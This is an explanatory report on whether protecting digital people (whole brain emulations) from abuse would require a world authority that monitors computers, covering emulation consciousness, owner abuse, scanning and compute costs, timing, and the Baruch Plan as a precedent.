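# Would Protecting Digital People Require a World Government That Monitors Computers?

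## Digital people and the case for watching computers

A digital person is a computer simulation of a human mind, detailed enough to think and react as that human would. Nobody can make one today, but it hasn't been shown to be impossible. Much of the writing about digital people concerns whether a person would survive as their copy, or what would happen to wages if employers could copy workers. A smaller part concerns power, because a digital person would live on a machine that somebody else may own. From outside, a computer on which someone is suffering could look like any other, so some writers conclude that society would have to be able to look inside. It is much less clear whether that calls for a single world authority, and whether such an authority would be more dangerous than the abuse it was meant to stop.

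### How a mind could run as software

The most discussed way to create digital people is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and reproducing how it works in software. A mind made this way is called an emulation, and making one from a particular human is called mind uploading. In a common version of the plan, which destroys the original brain, technicians freeze the brain, scan it layer by layer to record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a program that simulates how neurons behave.

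In the *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written essays on how technology could transform this century, divides the work of creating a digital person into four parts. Neuroscientists have to find out which details of the brain's activity matter, programmers have to write software that simulates those details, a computer has to run the software, and the simulated mind needs a virtual body and a virtual environment that supplies everything it senses. Karnofsky expects the neuroscience to be the hard part and says that researchers seem nowhere near ready to start. He guesses that today's hardware could run the simulation.

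Three properties of a digital person matter for the question of power. First, anyone with access to a digital person's file can copy it, as with other software. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of theses written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so mistreating a thousand copies would do a thousand times the harm of mistreating one.

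The second is speed. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, the essay that the FAQ accompanies, Karnofsky mentions digital people running perhaps thousands or millions of times as fast as humans. At a thousand times human speed, a digital person would experience about six weeks in one hour of ordinary time.

The last is the environment, which does not have to follow the rules of the real world. Light, sound, hunger and pain all reach a digital person as signals from a program. Whoever controls the program could have what Karnofsky calls "almost unlimited control" over that person.

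### Whether an emulation would be conscious

How much this matters morally depends largely on whether an emulation would have experiences, such as pain from a simulated burn. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would. Karnofsky agrees, and expects the view to be fairly common, though not universal, among philosophers of mind. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about "digital minds", a wider category that includes any computer system with subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, and respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind to qualify. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible or important, so the figure is poor evidence of what philosophers or scientists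 in general think.

The best-known argument for the view uses an imaginary operation. In Karnofsky's version:

1. Surgeons replace one neuron with an electronic device that receives the same signals and sends out the same signals in the same pattern. The patient behaves exactly as before.
2. They do this to every other neuron, one at a time. The brain's outputs never change, so nothing the patient says or does changes either.
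3. Had the patient noticed experience growing dimmer, the noticing could have affected behaviour, for instance by prompting a remark. Behaviour did not change, so the patient noticed nothing.
4. Engineers take the network of devices out of the head and feed it its signals directly. It is now a simulation of the brain running on a computer, and at no point did the patient notice a loss.

This argument has a gap. The set-up fixes the patient's reports in advance, so the patient would report no loss even if there were one. The philosopher David Chalmers, to whom Karnofsky refers readers for a longer treatment, tries to close the gap. If the finished network has no experience, then experience either vanished at one replacement or faded over many. If it vanished at one, a single neuron, or part of one, made the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded, the patient at some stage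 had lost, say, all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities much harder to believe than that experience continued.

That argument rests on plausibility, so a reader who can accept that a person could be so badly wrong about their own experience can resist it. It also assumes that a device could reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which would be false if some of it can't be computed. Opponents take the argument seriously. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as a challenge to non-physicalist theories of mind, using an induction in which one chip makes a negligible difference, so does the next, and therefore the all-silicon brain is conscious. This version is weaker than Chalmers's, since many negligible differences can add up to a large one.

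Those who doubt digital consciousness disagree among themselves about what is wrong with it. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classified 14 objections by how much each would rule out. Some critics deny that computation is what produces consciousness but leave room for a conscious digital machine. Others think the right structure would be very hard to build, and the strictest hold that no digital machine could ever have it. Complaints about the design of present AI systems have little force against an emulation, which copies the design of a brain. The serious objections concern physics and biology:

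- Philosophers sympathetic to a biological view, John Searle among them, hold that consciousness depends on the brain as a biological organ. A simulated brain would then be no more conscious than simulated water is wet.
- Defenders of integrated information theory tie consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, and an ordinary chip running a brain simulation may have a very different structure from a brain.
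- Some think that the brain's processing is essentially analog, in which case a digital machine could imitate it without having what matters.

Chalmers replies to the point about water that simulation preserves some properties and loses others. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer really does compute, and he thinks simulation preserves consciousness too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) answers the physical objections differently, by requiring the simulation to reproduce any structure that matters to consciousness. This should satisfy critics who think the emulators have left out a detail, but it is less useful against defenders of integrated information theory, who hold that the structure has to exist in the chip, whatever the program describes. Bostrom and Shulman reject that theory because it allows a system to be highly conscious,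 or barely conscious, regardless of whether it has any of the psychological functions that go with consciousness in people. They think a good theory should help explain why people talk about consciousness at all.

If the critics are right that digital people would not be conscious, the economic and political argument still mostly holds. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, sets aside whether emulations have mental states, because they could replace human workers, officials and soldiers either way. Karnofsky similarly argues that unconscious digital people would still believe they were conscious, would still be enormously productive, and would probably decide what life was like for biological humans. But most of the reason for protecting them would disappear. Humans would then bear all the risks of a powerful world authority set up to protect programs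 that feel nothing.

Nobody is likely to know for certain whether there is somebody inside a computer, and Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, argues that this doubt does not excuse carelessness. He imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building, hear what may be knocking from inside, and release the gas because they are not sure. The comparison supports precaution, but Bostrom mainly has in mind easy and inexpensive steps. Monitoring the world's computers would be difficult and expensive, so it needs a stronger justification than the mere possibility that somebody is inside one.

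### From "society" to a world authority

Bostrom and Shulman propose that "society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware" that could house digital minds, including private computers. Their main reason is that an owner could imprison, mistreat or kill such minds invisibly, so the minds may need something like child protective services. They also argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, and that dangerous AI systems may need close surveillance for a time. If most citizens and most of the economy end up inside computers, ordinary law on wages or safety at work will have to apply there too. They suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind that forgets anything it should not know. They propose all of this "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse it with confidence.

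The proposition is about a capacity to govern, which need not mean watching everyone all the time. It covers artificial minds of every kind, including digital people. Bostrom and Shulman do not say how large "society" is. National and local authorities handle child protection, which Bostrom and Shulman use as a comparison, and a single country could pass a law on computer inspection on its own.

The argument for global governance comes from Shulman's earlier paper and is mainly about competition. He describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for shared aims. He expects them to outcompete emulations that want to keep living, both in markets and between countries, unless some form of global governance controls the process. He borrows the term "singleton" for that governance.

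*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world government is a single political authority with power to make and enforce law in every country, and Bostrom treats it as one type of singleton among many. A superintelligent machine could be another, as could a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. But not every world government is a singleton. A government that ruled the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. By this definition, a world government that a rebellious province could bring down would not qualify either.

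A singleton could do what rival states may be unable to do, such as stopping an arms race. But Bostrom worries that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country turns bad, some of its people can leave, other countries can intervene, and better-run societies nearby give reformers a model. Under a bad singleton, none of these remedies would exist, and he thinks that one with good enough surveillance and control of minds might last forever.

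### Three dystopias

Karnofsky's FAQ mentions three ways in which a world of digital people could go wrong, and monitoring bears on them differently.

One risk is private abuse. If server owners may run anything on their machines, they could experiment on copies of people, force the copies to work, or publish them for others to mistreat.

Another is a race to make copies and dominate the population, which could happen without anyone being cruel. On Shulman's account, employers would keep copying workers until wages barely covered the hardware's rent, and the groups that accepted the most deletion and the riskiest changes to their minds would win. Exploitation would then be normal. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) explores an extreme outcome of such processes, in which evolution keeps producing intelligent and complex organisation while, in Shulman's summary, happiness, humour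 and even conscious experience largely disappear.

The remaining danger is a tyranny that nobody can remove. An authority with access to every relevant computer could find abusers and hold back a copying race, but it could also find every dissident. Shulman writes that copies of one trusted official could staff an entire police force, with perhaps one for every resident, and that this could uphold a liberal constitution or produce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Tyranny could also start inside a digital community. In Karnofsky's example, the head of one reprograms its environment so that no citizen can ever change who is in power, and an outside inspector might be the only one able to stop it.

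### The argument in ten premises

In this report, a capable computer is any computer, or group of linked computers, that could run a digital person at some speed. A monitoring authority is a body that would inspect capable computers and enforce rules about them. The full case for a world monitoring authority needs something like the following premises.

1. An accurate emulation of a human would be conscious, or is likely enough to be that people ought to treat it as conscious.
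2. Whoever controls a capable computer could severely abuse the digital people on it without anyone outside seeing.
3. Humanity could set up an effective world authority before digital people arrive, or soon enough afterwards to matter.
4. Rules in some countries would not be enough, because abuse and competitive advantage would move to the others.
5. The authority could find the capable computers.
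6. It could inspect what they run at a bearable cost in money and privacy.
7. Its inspectors could tell a digital person from any other program.
8. Laws and institutions could keep the authority from abusing its access.
9. If they failed, people could still remove it.
10. No milder protection would do nearly as well.

The conclusion is that humanity should build the authority. The claim that *only* a world authority could prevent severe abuse depends on the premises about hidden abuse, rival countries and milder protections. Those premises could all be true even if the authority were impossible to build, in which case nobody could prevent the abuse. Someone who thinks the authority would lead to permanent tyranny can reject the premise that anyone could restrain or remove it and still accept all the others.

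None of these authors defends all ten. Bostrom and Shulman assert the first two and sketch how inspection might work. Shulman argues for the fourth on grounds of competition, but warns about the eighth and ninth. Karnofsky accepts the first two and calls for "effective enforcement of basic human rights", but his hopeful scenario includes no world government. In it, farsighted regulators give digital people full legal rights on privately owned servers.

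## What the owner of a computer could do to the people running on it

Without the legal rights in Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, server owners might be allowed to run anything on their servers, including a digital copy of anyone. In his example, the first person to abuse a copy may be the person who was copied. Someone who agrees that their copy will do a year of dull work is agreeing on behalf of another person, who then has to do it.

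Much of this behavior would be profitable, so even owners who weren't cruel would have a reason for it. Karnofsky describes how willing digital people might work. A person makes hundreds of copies, each copy tries a different approach to a problem, and the person keeps and multiplies the most successful one. Under the server-owner rule, an owner could do the same with someone who had never agreed, and delete the copies that did worse. A copy who refused would have little to bargain with, since the owner would control their food, their company and whether they were in pain.

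Researchers would also have a motive to mistreat digital people. Karnofsky expects digital people to transform social science, because two copies of one person start out exactly alike. To find out whether meditation helps, a researcher could have one copy meditate for several years and compare that copy with one who did not. He warns that without proper protection of informed consent, this would allow an enormous amount of abuse. Few people would agree to the experiments that researchers most need copies for, such as decades of isolation.

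An owner could also reset a digital person to an earlier state. Karnofsky imagines a ruler whose virtual environment resets to undo any threat to his power, but a private owner could use resets to erase a complaint. After a month of mistreatment, the owner could restore the file saved on the first morning. The victim would remember nothing, be unable to warn anyone, and begin the month again. The suffering would still have happened, and Bostrom and Shulman count repetition as one way there can be more of an experience. On their view, twelve such months amount to a year of mistreatment, even though the victim never remembers more than a few weeks of it.

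Publishing a copy of a person would be the hardest of these acts to reverse. Once strangers have the file, ordering the first owner to delete it would not help the copies already running elsewhere. If a country adopted the server-owner rule and later changed its mind, it would still have to find those copies.

Karnofsky links to a short story about such a world, "Lena" by qntm (the British writer and programmer Sam Hughes). It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first digital snapshot of a human brain. Courts have ruled that the man it came from had no legal right to restrict its use, so anyone may copy it, and users value it partly because it starts out as a compliant worker. The story is fiction, not evidence of what would happen, but it illustrates how the server-owner rule could lead to harm without much malice, since the users mostly want to get some work done.

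### Theft and manufactured consent

A law against running people without their permission would still leave the problem of theft. Pirating a program today infringes a copyright, but Bostrom and Shulman compare pirating a person to kidnapping, because the copy has all the original's memories and wakes up in a stranger's computer. The original may notice nothing, and no family would report anyone missing, so the police would have no reason to look. Thieves would also have a financial motive, because a group of copies might earn their living from a skill that only they have, and one stolen file would let a competitor sell the same skill.

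Bostrom and Shulman think that a digital mind capable of informed consent should work only if it consents, but they do not think consent is always enough to protect such a mind, even one as capable as a human adult.

One reason is copying. Suppose one person in 100,000 would happily work sixteen hours a day for nothing. An employer today might never meet such a person, and would struggle to staff a factory with them. An employer of digital people would need to find only one and, if that person agreed to be copied, could fill every post with workers who really do consent. Everyone who wanted wages or a day off would have to compete with them. Bostrom and Shulman fear that market demand for such compliance could produce "an enormous exploited underclass".

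An owner could also engineer a digital person's consent. The crude way is to edit the person's goals directly. A subtler way is to try a thousand ways of asking, restoring the person from the same saved file before each attempt, and keep the one that works. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a person to find psychological weak points, then exploit them in every other copy.

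The objection to a workforce of copies that agrees to its work and seems to like it depends on whether the copies are in fact miserable. If they are, Bostrom and Shulman argue that nobody should make a mind that will probably suffer, even one that would be glad to exist. If the copies are content, the objection has to be about their position in society, and readers will differ on how serious that is. Most of the argument for monitoring concerns the miserable copies.

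### Why it would be hard to get away

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked through many of these dangers in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). The paper proposes a principle of analogy for emulated animals, which scientists will probably make before they emulate a human. Since nobody can be sure whether an emulated mouse feels anything, researchers should assume that it may have the same mental life as a real mouse and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg as saying that pinching its simulated tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real one. In a talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

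Some of the harms Sandberg describes could happen to human emulations without anyone intending them. A flawed scan might produce someone in constant distress, or someone who can't express a wish. Their keepers would then have to decide whether to switch them off or store them indefinitely. Sandberg also asks whether an emulation has a right to run at normal speed so that it can take part in the society outside. An owner could isolate a digital person by slowing them down. Someone running at a thousandth of normal speed would experience about nine hours each year, and would feel only a few weeks pass while their friends grew old.

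Sandberg's central point is that emulated people are vulnerable. Their survival depends on hardware they may not control, anyone with access to the system can erase or change them, and illegal copying may leave no trace. He suggests strict privacy for emulations and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on. Ownership would reverse the server-owner rule, since the person running on the server would own it. Strict privacy is hard to reconcile with monitoring, because an inspector would need a way around it.

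*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) makes the idea more exact with a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, they can get it only from the other person, and that person is free to withhold it. For Chomanski, people become less vulnerable as more independent suppliers appear, as the need becomes less important, or as rules limit what a supplier may refuse. A digital person on a private server may have one supplier for everything, including their next moment of existence, and under the server-owner rule that supplier could refuse anything. Small children are almost as dependent, but they grow up. Airline passengers depend on the pilot for survival, but they chose to board and will get off in a few hours.

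A human captive can sometimes shout, run or attract a neighbour's attention, and the captor has to bring food and keep a locked room. Holding a digital person on a server takes little more than electricity, and even death may not free them, because the owner can run the person's file again.

The owner might also be able to make the suffering worse than anything a body can produce, though this is the most speculative part of the argument. An unmodified emulation would presumably feel no more pain than a human brain allows, and going beyond that would take edits that nobody now knows how to make. Owners could more easily remove the things that now cut suffering short, such as fainting, because they would control the simulated body.

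The mere possibility of cruelty is a weak reason to monitor computers, since people can already torture animals in secret and society does not inspect every home because of it. The case for monitoring is stronger if a single offender could do far more harm than before, which depends mainly on how easily digital people could be copied and how fast they could be run.

### Ten thousand years in one

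Suppose an owner runs ten copies of a person for one calendar year at 1,000 times normal speed. To find the total time they live through, multiply the number of copies by the speed and by the calendar time:

10 copies × 1,000 × 1 year = 10,000 subjective years.

Each copy lives through 1,000 years for every year the computer runs. If the owner leaves it on for a weekend, each copy lives about five and a half years. If the police need a month to get from the first tip to the right machine, each copy lives another 83 years before they arrive.

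The calculation assumes that subjective time rises in proportion to computing speed, as Bostrom and Shulman hold. This may be more complicated in practice, because a faster computer does not always run a given program faster. The calculation also counts every copy in full. That should be uncontroversial when the ten copies have different experiences, since they are then ten people with different lives. If all ten have identical experiences, the total depends on Bostrom and Shulman's more debatable view that a second identical run doubles the experience.

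Nobody knows how living for a thousand years would affect a human mind. An owner who worried about that could reset the person after each year and run the same year a thousand times.

### How common cruelty would be

Whether it is right to make digital people at all may depend on how many owners would act like this. Chomanski argues for this with a story in which a genie offers to let a man called Balthasar turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects. The child's body would contain an undetectable device that only Balthasar can operate, and that can change the child's moods and personality or kill them at the press of a button. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always does what justice requires, but must refuse if people there delight in suffering. Most real people fall between these extremes, and Chomanski concludes that the answer depends on how far others can be trusted,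 or given reasons, to leave such power unused.

People who expect a lot of cruelty point first to how players behave in games. Some torment simulated characters for fun, and others go to great lengths to ruin a game for strangers, with nothing to gain but the strangers' misery. The simulated characters feel nothing, but this behavior suggests that some people would be cruel if they had complete power over a person.

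People who are less worried reply that players who torment game characters are play-acting, because they know nobody is there. On this view, the main danger is that owners will mistake a digital person for a more detailed game character, which education can correct. Law and social disapproval would restrain most owners who understood but did not care, as they now restrain people who might otherwise hurt a dog. They expect that some torture would continue, as it does today, but that it would stay rare.

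This reply relies too much on knowledge as a deterrent. People who commit child abuse, domestic violence and violence against prisoners know that their victims are conscious, and many cases never come to light. Other people hold back because they fear the consequences, and a private computer would remove much of that fear. A biological owner could also excuse the abuse by telling himself that the victim was only software.

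The effect of law is also uncertain. Chomanski cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. This weakens the case for using child protection as a model, as Bostrom and Shulman do, but it does not show that children would be as safe if abusing them were legal.

Harmless substitutes for real suffering might help a little. Bostrom and Shulman would allow both performances by well-off digital actors who play suffering characters and programs that imitate suffering without feeling it, if such programs are possible. These would satisfy people who want to watch suffering, but not someone who wants a real victim.

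A more distant hope is that people will use the same technology to make themselves kinder, because kind people cooperate better. But committed sadists seem unlikely to choose this, and ordinary people might worry that becoming kinder would leave them defenceless against those who hadn't.

The strongest version of the optimistic case accepts that digital people would make torture cheaper, much as the internet made pornography cheaper, and that there would be more of it as a result. But it holds that the lower price would create few new torturers, because very few people want to torture anyone at any price. That may well be true, but we still wouldn't know how much torture each of them would commit.

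### How rare abusers would have to be

Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, one person in a million is holding somebody captive, a rate invented to make the arithmetic easy. A victim-year is one year of captivity for one victim. We can use this unit to compare these captors with owners who do what the owner in the example did.

| Offenders | What each does | Victim-years per year |
|---|---|---|
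| 100 | Holds one human captive | 100 |
| 100 | Runs ten copies at 1,000 times normal speed | 1,000,000 |
| 1, after law and education stop 99 in 100 | Runs ten copies at 1,000 times normal speed | 10,000 |
| 1 per century | Runs ten copies at 1,000 times normal speed for one year | 100 on average |

A law that stopped 99 of every 100 offenders would be an extraordinary success by present standards, but the rest would still cause a hundred times as much harm as the human captors do. To cause only as much harm as the captors, offenders would have to be 10,000 times as rare, or one person in ten billion, which is fewer than one on Earth today. With 1,000 copies instead of ten, they would have to be one in a trillion, and no school system or police force has ever made a crime that rare.

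Running digital people faster costs more money, which weakens the comparison. Running one person at 1,000 times normal speed takes at least roughly as much computing as running 1,000 people at normal speed, so the offender in the example needs enough hardware for 10,000 digital people. Someone whose computer can run only one person at normal speed can inflict one victim-year per year, the same as a human captor, however they divide the computing between copies. If private computers stay that small, the case for relying on law and education still holds, at least against lone sadists.

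The amount of computing in abusers' hands matters more than the number of abusers. The largest owners of computing would probably be companies and governments, which would be more likely to mistreat digital people for profit or convenience than for pleasure. Bostrom and Shulman compare this danger to factory farming, which continues even though many people think it is wrong. People may find it harder to excuse the suffering of other humans than that of animals, but slave owners did so for centuries. Teaching people that digital people can suffer would not be enough if a large part of the economy depended on ignoring their suffering.

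Large owners would find secrecy harder. Chomanski notes that making emulations would probably require substantial resources and many staff, any of whom might talk, and that investigators might find hidden laboratories by their energy use. These obstacles apply much more to creating the first emulation than to running a stolen file, which might need only one person and a rented computer.

How much to worry about private cruelty therefore depends on questions nobody has worked out in detail. Rapid economic growth driven by AI could greatly increase the number of computers, but nobody has a good estimate of how many of them private individuals would own, or how many digital people they could run. It is also unclear how a government could enforce a ban on abuse without monitoring computers very closely, and whether it could monitor them that closely without destroying privacy or gaining too much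 power. Later generations will know more and may have more capable minds to help them answer these questions, but by then the stolen files may already be in circulation, and the owners who profit from the old rules may be powerful enough to keep those rules in place.

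## Whether uploading could arrive before an effective world authority

The case for a world monitoring authority depends partly on timing, because rules made after stolen files are circulating may come too late. Both uploading and such an authority look a long way off. AI could bring uploading forward by decades, but it is much less clear that anything could bring the authority forward as much.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists three requirements for uploading: a detailed enough scan of a brain, a working model in which each simulated neuron responds as the real one would, and enough computing power to run the model. According to Bostrom, steady progress could meet all three by very roughly the middle of this century.

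*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveyed progress on all three and estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. It distinguishes an emulation, which must behave like the original for the same internal reasons, from a simulation, which only has to behave like it. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would remember the event, or know that it did not. A convincing chatbot of a dead relative therefore doesn't show that digital people are close.

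### Scanning

Researchers map the connections in a brain after the animal has died. They fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map is called a connectome. The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues' account of five animals.

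| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | What the best models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, from about ten worms | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | Some eye movements, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, and one male's entire central nervous system | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
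| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | No individual's wiring; only networks of similar size |

The human sample came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had proofread only 104 of them when the data were first released. The images took up 1.4 petabytes. Images of a whole human brain at fine resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or about an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Good compression might shrink that by a factor of 128.

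Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full emulation programme for a mouse to cost at least $100 million and perhaps on the order of $1 billion. They also say that proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion at current prices, so the lower figures presumably assume better software. They give no total for a human, but cite an estimate that scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Advanced instruments cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion.

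Proofreading would probably cost far more than that. The full cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than zebrafish neurons. This is a rough estimate, and the cost per neuron is still falling, but nobody could afford a human connectome with the methods of 2025.

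### Turning a map into a working brain

Biologists published the first worm connectome in 1986. Almost forty years later, one of the best models of the worm, BAAIWorm, covers 136 of its 300 neurons and can steer a simulated body towards a chemical. A real worm also sleeps, searches for food, prefers certain temperatures and learns which smells to avoid.

The map was not enough because it shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one affects the next. It also leaves out most of the chemistry, including neuropeptides, small proteins that drift between neurons and change how they behave. When researchers activated worm neurons one at a time and recorded the others, the signals often took routes that the map did not predict.

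Research on the fly gives more reason for optimism. A model published in 2024 used the connections of more than 127,000 fly neurons. It treated every neuron as the same simple electrical unit and had one adjustable number, the overall strength of the connections. Its predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases, so researchers can evidently learn a lot about what a circuit does from its wiring. But the neurons in this model stay silent until stimulated, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that no one has yet simulated a whole fly brain with every neuron active at its normal resting level.

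A digital person would also have to learn. Brains store what they learn partly by making and removing connections between neurons, over periods from minutes to weeks, and neuroscientists can't yet follow those changes reliably. A model that got every electrical signal right for thirty seconds but never formed a memory might pass for a person in a very short conversation, though it would be of little use as a worker.

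Recording from living brains would help to fill these gaps, but this is very hard to do in large brains. Researchers have recorded about a million neurons at once in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain, at two measurements a second. In humans, a single probe inserted during surgery has recorded about a hundred neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a living human brain will probably never be possible. They suggest studying small animals to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, then applying this to a map of a human brain. Nobody knows whether this would work. The physicist Richard Jones, whom *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites, argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to go down to the level of molecules.

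### Computing power

Computing is the most advanced of the three. One team in China has run a network of 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion connections on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from medical brain scans, so the network wasn't a copy of anyone's brain, but it shows that existing machines can run a network about the size of a human brain.

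According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main limits are now memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data. A biologically detailed human model running in real time would need a supercomputer in today's largest class. Karnofsky's guess that current hardware could run a digital person therefore looks reasonable, provided fairly simple simulated neurons are good enough.

### Whether AI could bring uploading forward

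In the *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky says he thinks digital people could come within a few decades, because he expects advanced AI to speed up scientific research dramatically. If it does, many technologies that now look remote, including uploading, could arrive close together. Based on neuroscience alone, he would expect uploading to take a very long time, and he says he knows of no good way to forecast when neuroscientists will be ready to start.

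AI is good at proofreading, the most expensive part of mapping a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost of an electron microscopy project. They also describe a 2025 preprint about an AI system, PATHFINDER, that reportedly lets people proofread 84 times as much in the same time. Other groups have not yet shown that this speedup holds for other kinds of data.

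AI has begun to do research in other fields too. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific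 discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Even a brilliant AI neuroscientist would need data from real brains. Light scatters in tissue, which stops microscopes from seeing individual cells more than about a millimetre and a half deep, and intelligence alone would not remove that limit. The amount of data needed may also be large. In one study, a statistical model trained on 284 worms could predict their brain activity up to about twenty seconds ahead, and the study's figures imply that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. AI might design better instruments and run more experiments at once, but somebody would still have to build the laboratories. It is therefore more believable that uploading would follow powerful AI within decades than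 within months.

### Why the order of the three technologies matters

Suppose computing power is the last of the three to be ready. The first emulation then runs on one of the world's largest supercomputers, perhaps a hundred times slower than a human thinks, and its makers can afford only one copy. As computers get cheaper over the following years, a second laboratory runs an emulation, then a few companies do. Governments can see emulations spreading while the computers that can run one are still few enough to count.

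The situation would be very different if the working model came last, after the hardware. To use invented numbers, suppose that an emulation needs 100 chips and that the world's data centres already contain ten million. On the day somebody solves the last problem in neuroscience, those chips could run 100,000 copies, and the makers would only need to copy a file. An authority that began work that day would have to deal with capable computers all over the world, most of them already in use for other things.

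Today's technology looks more like the second case, since computing is well ahead of scanning and modelling. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives another reason to expect a sudden change. Most technology improves gradually because people design it piece by piece, but an emulator copies a finished design that evolution produced. The commenter compares this with picking the lock on another civilisation's store of advanced machines, where years of improving the lockpicks produce nothing useful until the lock opens.

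Governments might still get some warning. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that scanning a human brain with current methods would take a plant the size of a modern chip factory, with thousands of microscopes. If scanning were the last step to be solved, other countries would have a good chance of noticing the plant. If modelling were last, the scan might already be archived, and a small team could finish the job with software. An emulated mouse would give governments another reason to hurry, but Zanichelli and colleagues think it would probably also set off huge investment in emulating humans, so developers would hurry too.

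Scanning a person would probably stay expensive after the first success, while copying the resulting file would be cheap from the start. The early digital population might then consist of enormous numbers of copies of a few people, and thieves would have a very strong incentive to steal those people's files.

### Whether to hurry the research

Today's data centres weaken the argument that neuroscientists should work faster so that the first emulations arrive while computers are still too scarce to run many of them.

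People who worry about advanced AI also raise a serious objection. Researchers working toward a complete emulation would learn how parts of the brain learn and reason, and AI companies could use those discoveries long before anyone could emulate a person. A project that got halfway might speed up dangerous AI and never produce a digital person. Secrecy would not help much, because a very large research effort would have to stay secret for many years. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would not help either, since it could produce a system that was highly capable but less and less like a human.

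The objection is weaker against simply mapping brains, which may reveal little about how they learn. It would also be much weaker if AI companies had already found the same methods another way. But it is a good reason not to rush, and going slowly would give governments more time to build institutions. If AI ends up doing most of the neuroscience, however, a few decades of human restraint might delay uploading very little.

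### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to create a powerful world authority quickly. In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. A group of American advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon produced a proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. They thought that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because peaceful and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. They proposed instead that an international body control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country that operated such a plant on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave.

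Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a version of this plan on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before agreeing on controls. The Soviet government would not give up its veto, and it saw foreign control of its mines and factories as interference. It was also working on its own bomb. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific that July while the talks continued. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and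 Poland abstaining, but a world authority would have been useless without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

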